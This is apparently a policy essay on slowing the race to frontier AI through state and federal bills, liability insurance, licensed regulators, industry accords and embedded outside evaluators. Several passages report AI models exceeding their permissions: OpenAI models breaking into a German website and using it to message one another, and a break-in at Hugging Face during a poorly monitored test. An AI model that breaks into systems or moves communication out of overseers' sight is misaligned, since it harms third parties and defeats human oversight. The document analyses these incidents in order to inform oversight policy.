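These laws affect the race indirectly, by making it harder to cut corners in secret, but none of them makes a company wait for approval. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can hold each other back only if each would soon notice the other speeding up. Published test results and incident reports make this easier to notice, but they could also backfire if a company learns from them that a rival is just behind and hurries to stay ahead.

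Without a duty to report, outsiders may learn of an incident late. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's models broke into a German website in May and used it as a message board for one another. OpenAI officials had known about the break-in for weeks before Reuters published the story in September. Five days after the story, Lehane wrote that companies should have to give prompt written notice to anyone whose systems their models break into.

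That was part of OpenAI's wider call for mandatory national rules. The company wanted requirements based on what a model can do, applied only to the few frontier laboratories, and it urged Congress to act before adjourning. Until Congress acted, OpenAI would support state laws, including the three in the table, hoping they would together form a national standard that Congress could copy. It also endorsed four more California bills, some of which it had declined to endorse before the recent jump in capabilities.

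Fines can be too small to discourage early deployment. A draft US federal bill from June set a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. OpenAI, with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, takes in that much every eleven minutes. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which for OpenAI would be around $1.5 billion. A company might well delay a launch by a week to avoid a fine of that size, but would be unlikely to do so to avoid a $1 million penalty.

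Congress has also changed its position on whether federal rules should replace state ones. The June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Its successor in July, the first version of the FRONTIER Act, would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would also have overridden state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). All three December proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. California's enforcement of SB 53 therefore matters well beyond the state, as *Trust but Verify* argues (Singer, Bateman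 and colleagues, 2026).

### Liability and insurance

A company has less reason to hurry if it has to pay for the harm it causes. In the simpler version of the earlier example, AGI is two years away, there is no prize, and six months of testing cuts the chance of a failure from 10% to 4%. Suppose a failure does 200 units of harm to other people. The table shows the company's expected earnings.

| What the company pays for | Release now | Test first |
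|---|---|---|
| None of the harm | 21.6 | 17.3 |
| 50 units of harm, which is all it can afford | 16.6 | 15.3 |
| Insurance for all 200 units, priced by risk | 1.6 | 9.3 |

In the middle row, a court can order the company to pay 200 units, but the company has only 50, so it still does better by rushing. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. An insurer with enough money would charge 20 units to cover the untested product and 8 to cover the tested one, and that 12-unit difference is more than the company gains by skipping the tests. The law would have to require this insurance, because the company expects to pay only 5 units without it and so wouldn't buy it voluntarily.

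People have long disputed whether insurance makes anyone safer, because an insured company has less to lose from an accident. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when insurers do enough to offset this. They can charge riskier companies more, inspect the companies they insure, require particular safeguards and leave companies to pay part of each loss. But some insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged companies to take steps that protect them in court without making anyone safer.

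Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hit people who aren't customers. If a chatbot gives bad advice, some users will leave, which already gives its maker a reason to improve it. But if an escaped AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital may not be a customer who can leave. Trout therefore proposes requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks, preferably through a single mutual, an insurer that the AI companies own together. Each company would then help pay for the others' accidents, which would give it a reason to watch them. Trout would not let a company set up its own insurer instead. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which could gain from such a law but didn't fund the research.

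The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The break-in at Hugging Face seems to fit that description, and it is close to the kind of accident where Trout thinks insurance works best.

Liability has limits that more insurance can't fix. Anthropic has warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Lawsuits are also slow, so a company that expects AGI in two years may not worry much about a court judgment in five, particularly if it expects to be enormously rich by then. In Gan's race model, most of the pressure to deploy too soon comes from the prize for finishing first, which a company could still win even if it had to pay for every accident.

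### Limits on the pace of development

The SAFE AI draft would let CAISI more directly limit the capability gains that companies compete for. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), CAISI could make companies set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development. It could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

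A legal limit on the pace of AI research matters because a company with better AI can use it to get further ahead. Suppose one company's AI lets it do three years' worth of research in a year, while its rival's slightly worse AI lets it do two. After a year, the leader's lead has grown by a year's worth of research. If the law held both to a year and a half's worth, the lead wouldn't grow. Companies would then gain much less from being slightly ahead when automation takes off, and so gain much less from cutting corners to get there.

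It is unclear how anyone would measure the rate of AI improvement. Researchers have no agreed unit of capability, and a company could argue for months about whether its model had improved by 20% or 40%. Representative George Whitesides has proposed the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which his office says would have CAISI track how far AI systems develop their successors without help. The bill wouldn't slow anyone down, but a regulator could hardly enforce a limit on the rate of improvement without similar monitoring.

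Inputs such as compute are easier to count, and *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions one option, a cap on the share of compute that a company uses for research and development. As in Gan's race model, this would probably slow development but widen deployment, because the company would use the remaining chips to serve more customers. Anyone worried about faulty products in hospitals and schools would therefore want rules on testing as well as the cap.

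California may be the first to act. On 18 November, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended giving the state authority to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to start work on the proposal with the legislature in January.

### Licensed private regulators

Governments could also leave most of the checking to private firms. In a regulatory market, the government sets targets and licenses private regulators, and every AI company has to hire one. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) added such regulators to the race model from *To regulate or not*. Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good tests, at a cost of 1 unit for each company it oversees. The companies see its choice and then decide whether to develop safely.

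How the government pays the regulators turns out to matter a great deal. It might seem sensible to pay a bounty, g, for every unsafe company they catch. But a good regulator frightens companies into behaving safely and then has nobody to catch. The alternative, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, is to pay g every time unless the regulator misses unsafe behaviour it should have found. In the model a poor regulator never catches anyone. If companies behave safely only under a good regulator, the regulators earn:

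| | Good regulator | Poor regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant incentive | g − 1 | 0 |

Under the bounty, no regulator wants to be good. Under the vigilant incentive, every regulator does as long as g is more than 1.

Regulators can make safe behaviour spread without catching every unsafe company. Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development and carries a 50% risk of a setback, the prize is much larger than the cost of safety, and a company that gets caught has to stop. The model's payoffs then imply that safe behaviour spreads once regulators catch about a third of unsafe companies. If the risk of a setback is only 10%, they have to catch about 56%. At that lower risk, companies would have earned more on average by developing unsafely, so successful regulation counts as over-regulation in the model unless a setback also hurts other people.

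The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, but the Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier labs. An auditor with one large client, out of about five possible, will be very reluctant to upset it. The institute suggests that at this scale the government itself could test models faster and more independently. The vigilant incentive needs capable government testers anyway, to find what the private regulators missed. Rare dangers could take years to find, and a poor regulator would keep collecting its fee in the meantime.

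The idea still has plenty of support. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues that AI moves faster than any law and that "a competitive market of independent verifiers" could keep up (quoted by Capitol Releases). Industry groups are warier. Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice told the Washington Examiner that the June draft's audits could put companies' trade secrets at risk.

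### The three federal proposals

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. The table draws on Hashim and colleagues to compare the proposals on other points.

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Schiff | Trahan | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
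| Republican sponsor | No | No | Yes (Maloy) |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | The government must approve the model | No binding federal safety standards | The model must meet government standards |
| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes |

SAFE AI would do the most to change the race. It would have evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release, so a company couldn't avoid the rules by keeping its best model to itself. It is also the least finished, since its sponsors have published only a discussion draft. The FRONTIER Act would require the least of companies, although its July version already let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment, and the revised version adds recursive self-improvement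 as a category of catastrophic risk.

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September to ban artificial superintelligence. An effective ban would end the race to build it, at least among American companies. But the ban would need a definition of superintelligence that a court could apply, and companies could still race to build systems that fall just short of that definition. That month Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators didn't expect the ban, Kennedy's bill or a safety bill from Senator Josh Hawley to advance.

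### A law that starts in eighteen months

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures wouldn't take effect until 18 months after it passed. How much this delay matters depends almost entirely on when AGI arrives. The table shows how long the law's main duties would apply before then.

| | AGI in December 2028 | AGI in December 2041 |
|---|---|---|
| Congress passes the law in December 2026 | 6 months | 13.5 years |
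| Congress passes the law in June 2027 | None | 13 years |

For someone who expects AGI in two years, a six-month delay in Congress makes these duties useless. That person should care much more about the parts of the bill that take effect early, such as the Commerce Secretary's power to order an emergency halt, and about what governments can do without a new federal law. Such action can be fast. For example, the White House's SI Force, which oversees advanced AI, has told frontier companies to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

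Someone who expects AGI in fifteen years can treat the 18 months as time well spent, because the regulator can use them to hire people who understand the models and to write standards that work. A badly designed rule would do more damage if AGI is that far off, because companies would have to follow it for more than a decade.

Many people aren't sure which of these they believe. Suppose an official sees a 30% chance of AGI within two years, spread evenly over that time. Even if the law passed today, there would be a 22.5% chance of AGI arriving before the law's duties began. At that level of risk, the law still seems to me worth pursuing, but not enough to rely on alone.

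A start date also creates a deadline. A company that releases a new model every three months could release six before the duties began, and it would have a good reason to hurry the sixth. Legislators can reduce this incentive by applying the rules to models already on sale. The EU did so, but gave companies two more years to comply for models released before August 2025.

Some people think even two years is optimistic. Hashim and colleagues quote the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees roughly a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. They still think giving up on legislation would be a mistake, because Congress can move quickly when it wants to and the states may move sooner. The history of these bills gives that view some support, since it took about six months to get from a June draft that would have overridden state laws to three proposals that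 wouldn't.

### Loss of ground to China, and other objections

*Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown in September, saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" American law can't make Chinese companies test their models at home, so the drawback of a rule, like that of a pause, depends on how much of the American lead it uses up. An incident report takes a few days of somebody's work, while a tight limit on capability growth could use up the whole lead if it lasted long enough, which makes it the hardest of these rules to justify without some agreement with China. Lehane answers that a technical lead is worth little if people don't trust the technology enough to adopt it, which is a fair point about sales but less so about military power.

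Another worry is that large companies will use regulation to keep out small ones, which can't afford lawyers and auditors. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was meant to avoid this by covering only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and putting companies into tiers by how much they spend on AI, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Very few small firms train models that large.

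Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Hashim argues that it might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. This suggests that Anthropic was not seeking rules so heavy that only the largest companies could follow them. The more immediate risk seems to be that leading companies will lobby for weak rules that prevent stronger ones.

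Delay also harms people, but with a fixed review period the wait doesn't build up. If a new model comes out every three months and each review takes two, customers still get a new model every three months, each two months later than they otherwise would. The harm is much greater if reviewers fall behind, which is another reason to give the agency enough staff.

Finally, a rule written in 2026 may make no sense by 2029. For example, the 10²⁶ threshold could miss a dangerous model that somebody trained more efficiently. Legislators can avoid some of this by letting an agency update the details. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as "built to adapt as the technology changes". However, an agency that can tighten the rules can usually loosen them too, and the companies it regulates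 will ask it to.

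## What can agreements between companies and checks inside them achieve?

Without waiting for Congress, companies can agree to slow down together, let outsiders inspect their work, or promise in advance to share what they gain. These arrangements are mostly voluntary, so their effect depends largely on whether a company would keep its word when breaking it might help it reach AGI first.

### What a common rule needs

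One company's restraint does little to reduce the risk if its rivals carry on. In Gan's race model, the probability of catastrophe is 75% when three companies each put half their compute into research. It falls to 68% if one company cuts that share to 10%, and to 52% if all three do.

A joint promise wouldn't hold by itself either, because each company could gain by secretly speeding up. In the model, three companies that tie each have a one-in-three chance of winning the prize. The table applies Gan's formula to a company that gets ahead before the others notice, assuming a made-up prize of $1 trillion. It leaves out the extra danger from going faster.

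| Secret head start | Chance of winning | Expected gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 35% | $17 billion |
| Six months | 44% | $106 billion |
| One year | 55% | $218 billion |

If the other companies notice within a month and catch up, a guaranteed penalty of $20 billion would be enough to deter cheating. If they need a year, the penalty would have to be more than ten times as large. For comparison, the EU could fine OpenAI at most about $1.5 billion for breaking its rules on general-purpose models.

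A common rule therefore needs a measure that everyone accepts, such as the share of compute used for research, and a way to check it quickly. A company has to lose more by breaking the rule than it could gain, and the rule has to cover every company close enough to the frontier to take the lead.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

None of this existed in July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to back international work on the methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The 1,386 signatories include Amodei, Pachocki, Sutskever and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

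The AI workers didn't ask any company to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one. Experts told Nolan that the companies wanted a neutral, government-backed body that could verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules.

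The American government can already restrict access to AI models. In the two months before the statement, it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks, and it made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But Nolan describes these restrictions as having few rules and little transparency, so companies couldn't have relied on them to plan a joint slowdown.

Signatories give up very little by signing the statement, and it commits their employers to nothing. It could still help if the race is a coordination game and not a prisoner's dilemma, because it shows each company that people at its rivals are worried too. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need a way to coordinate.

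### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training as well as after release.
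- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal requirements and sets no penalties, although its text leaves open turning the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding".

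Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because each company can still put as much compute into research as it likes. It could still make the race less dangerous by getting companies to do more safety work. In the model, raising every company's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, even though the companies respond by moving compute from customers to research, whose share rises from 50% to 75%. With the same safety share and a common limit on research, the probability would be 4%.

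Better audits might instead make each hour of safety research more productive. In Gan's model, a 25% gain in productivity would lower the probability to 63% if companies didn't speed up in response, but they do, so it falls only to 66%. The model doesn't cover the accord's monitoring, which may matter more than these figures suggest. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test that OpenAI wasn't monitoring properly, and the first layer addresses that kind of failure.

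The accord's supporters think self-regulation is the right approach. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reports. Sacks has also argued that an approval agency like the one for medicines could make America lose the AI race, because the country is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and "every month counts" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). On that view, the accord's lack of a limit on speed is an advantage. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

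Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. This gives companies a commercial reason to keep their word, since customers buy less from a company they distrust. But the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the audits. If an auditor found a serious fault before a launch, the company could still go ahead, and its customers might never know about the fault.

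In July, Demis Hassabis had proposed a stronger measure, a "Frontier AI Standards Body" that would test models before release. The industry would fund it, the federal government would oversee it, and its voluntary reviews could eventually become binding (Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026)). OpenAI has also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and Lehane wrote that OpenAI would work with other companies on voluntary standards even without government support. Neither proposal has produced a common limit yet.

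### China's reaction

No Chinese company signed the accord. That is a serious gap because Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, reached frontier-level performance in the summer, as Axios reports.

China's government hasn't welcomed American calls for a slowdown. In September, after Amodei proposed one and warned that a Chinese lead would pose grave danger, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" served nobody's interests (TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*). He spoke more than two weeks before the accord and was responding to a plan that presented China as a threat, so his remarks are weak evidence of how China would respond to an offer that restricted both countries equally. Trump has refused to slow American development and seems unlikely to make such an offer.

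Some researchers want governments to go much further than pacing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in capability while letting people keep using today's safe applications. This would completely separate development from deployment, since hospitals and schools could go on adopting AI for years while the most advanced systems became no more capable. The treaty would also need much stricter verification than the accord, because a country that cheated could gain a decisive lead.

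### Could a slowdown break competition law?

Competition law normally forbids rivals from fixing prices, dividing up markets or agreeing to produce less. An agreement to delay better models could look like an agreement to produce less, even if the companies made it for safety. According to a law firm that Gan cites, the meetings the accord calls for may also raise concerns.

The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Under US Justice Department guidance, courts judge qualifying research ventures and work on common standards by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition instead of condemning them automatically. Gan thinks this supports treating safety and pacing standards differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

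Agreements to slow down are also hard to verify. A company would want to know its rival's training schedule and how it uses its chips, but competitors shouldn't exchange that kind of information. An independent evaluator could examine both companies' records and report only whether each had kept to the agreed limit.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to get a model only when it was finished, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing at that stage couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. The evaluators want to work inside the companies, where they can also examine training and internal use.

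On 12 September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. Altman then pledged the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

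The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. Its sources are EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes Apollo's terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
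| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, data, records and staff, to examine four agreed claims |
| What the company can keep out of reports | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). At OpenAI, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but a delay of a few weeks could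 also mean that a worrying finding is published only after a launch.

OpenAI's arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Transluce has only six weeks on site, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but suspects OpenAI is retreating from the pledge, because the company presented the pilot as fulfilling the weaker White House accord. OpenAI may still expand access later.

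METR has already shown what evaluators can find in private documents. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative (Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Nobody outside the company could have made that correction without access to the private version. But Brinsa complains that the public got METR's conclusion without most of the evidence behind it.

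Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can hold Anthropic to account, arguing that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that the two are too close. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks that if METR were bound by the rules for accountants, it would probably have to withdraw.

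The objection about authority is the most serious. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cited as a precedent, work for a government that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish its findings. A company can also stop cooperating. In September, Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the two had worked together in the past (Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

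Evaluators could still make it harder to break a promise secretly. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so in principle it could confirm to each that the other had slowed down. If a company suddenly dismissed its evaluators, its rivals and the government would have good reason to suspect that something had changed, though this warning would help only if someone was ready to act on it.

### Boards, trusts and employees

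A board can stop a release, which an outside evaluator can't. But even a board with full legal control may be unable to use that control without the staff's support. In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. The board had no duty to make money for investors, but many employees had a financial stake in the company's success. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board was on its way out.

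Anthropic's trust has a similar weakness, because the founders and employees together can overrule it. They might do so if they were close to winning and thought the trust was about to make them lose.

OpenAI's current structure has more legal force behind it. When the company reorganised in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt a release, and directors must put OpenAI's mission ahead of shareholders' profits when they decide on safety. If OpenAI breaks these commitments, the attorneys general can look into it. However, the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and directors who believe humanity will be safest if OpenAI builds AGI first could see a rushed release as serving that mission.

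Employees are often the first to learn that a company is cutting corners, so it matters whether they can safely speak up. OpenAI used to make departing staff choose between their shares and their right to criticise the company, but dropped this policy in 2024 after it became public. California's SB 53 now bars large AI developers from punishing employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger, and requires them to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. This protection should be more reliable under pressure than a voluntary promise, because the company can't withdraw it.

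But it doesn't make executives listen. Before the July incident, the two OpenAI employees who were worried about monitoring took their warnings to top executives, who went ahead anyway. Lehane writes that OpenAI has since introduced clearer rules for when staff should escalate concerns. Automation may also weaken this check over time, because fewer people will see what is going on at a company whose AI does most of the research.

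### Changing the prize

Companies would have less reason to race if finishing first were worth less to them. For example, OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

If OpenAI kept this promise, it would remove a competitor just when the race was most dangerous. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two companies racing and 75% with three. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough to AGI, is safe enough and has the right values. It was still citing the charter's definition of AGI in September 2026, and some forecasters think AI could automate AI research in 2027, yet OpenAI has not announced that any rival meets the condition.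 Brockman also believes that OpenAI has already reached AGI. If he is right, no rival can get there first and the promise no longer applies. It would be very surprising if a company that has raised money at a valuation above $1 trillion dropped out of the race because of a condition this vague.

Companies could take the less drastic step of agreeing to share their profits. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which a company would commit in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. In one version, the largest contributions would begin once annual profits exceeded 1% of the world's economic output (more than $1 trillion). OpenAI's revenue is about $50 billion a year, so signing would cost it almost nothing today.

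How much sharing the prize slows a race depends on who gets the money. If the winner in Gan's model had to split half of the prize equally among all three companies, Gan's formula implies that the reward for getting ahead would halve. Racing companies would then put about 8% of their compute into research instead of 50% and take 29 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. If half the prize went to charity instead, the reward for getting ahead would fall by only a third, because the losers would get nothing extra. Sharing money would also do little to slow companies that mainly want power or fame, or that think the world is safer if they win.

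OpenAI's history shows how such a promise can fail. From 2019 it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest investors, and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit. It removed the cap when it reorganised in 2025, when it needed far more money from investors. The nonprofit received about a quarter of the company instead, so it will still benefit if OpenAI succeeds, but investors' gains no longer have a limit. A windfall clause would be harder to abandon if outsiders, such as rival companies, could enforce it in court.

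Gan also considers what would happen if every company published its research on AI capabilities at once. Nobody could get ahead, so companies would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. This scenario helps show how much of the rush comes from competition, but it is a poor plan for real companies. They would have to give up their most valuable secrets, and foreign rivals could read the findings too. Any company that kept one important discovery to itself would restart the race.

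### A public AI project

Governments could also build advanced AI themselves, in a project without shareholders. Supporters often compare this with CERN, the European physics laboratory, which many countries fund together. A public laboratory could spend longer on testing because it wouldn't need revenue from one model to fund the next.

A public project would help only if it replaced some of the competitors. If it joined three companies already racing, it could make them hurry more. In Gan's model, a fourth competitor raises the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 81%. A single project that replaced all the companies would end their race, but governments would have to buy or close some of the world's most valuable firms, and there would be no rival to turn to if the project's leaders became careless.

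Small public projects already exist. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose training data and methods anyone can inspect. Apertus was never close to the frontier, so it put no pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic to speed up or slow down. Reaching the frontier would cost far more, judging by Anthropic's commitments of $895.4 billion.

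Public ownership doesn't guarantee caution either. The American military has no shareholders, yet Hegseth ordered it to accept the risks of "imperfect alignment" rather than move too slowly. A national project could face the same pressure to hurry whenever its government thought a rival state was about to win. An international project that included both the United States and China would avoid this, but the two countries would first have to agree on much more than they do now.
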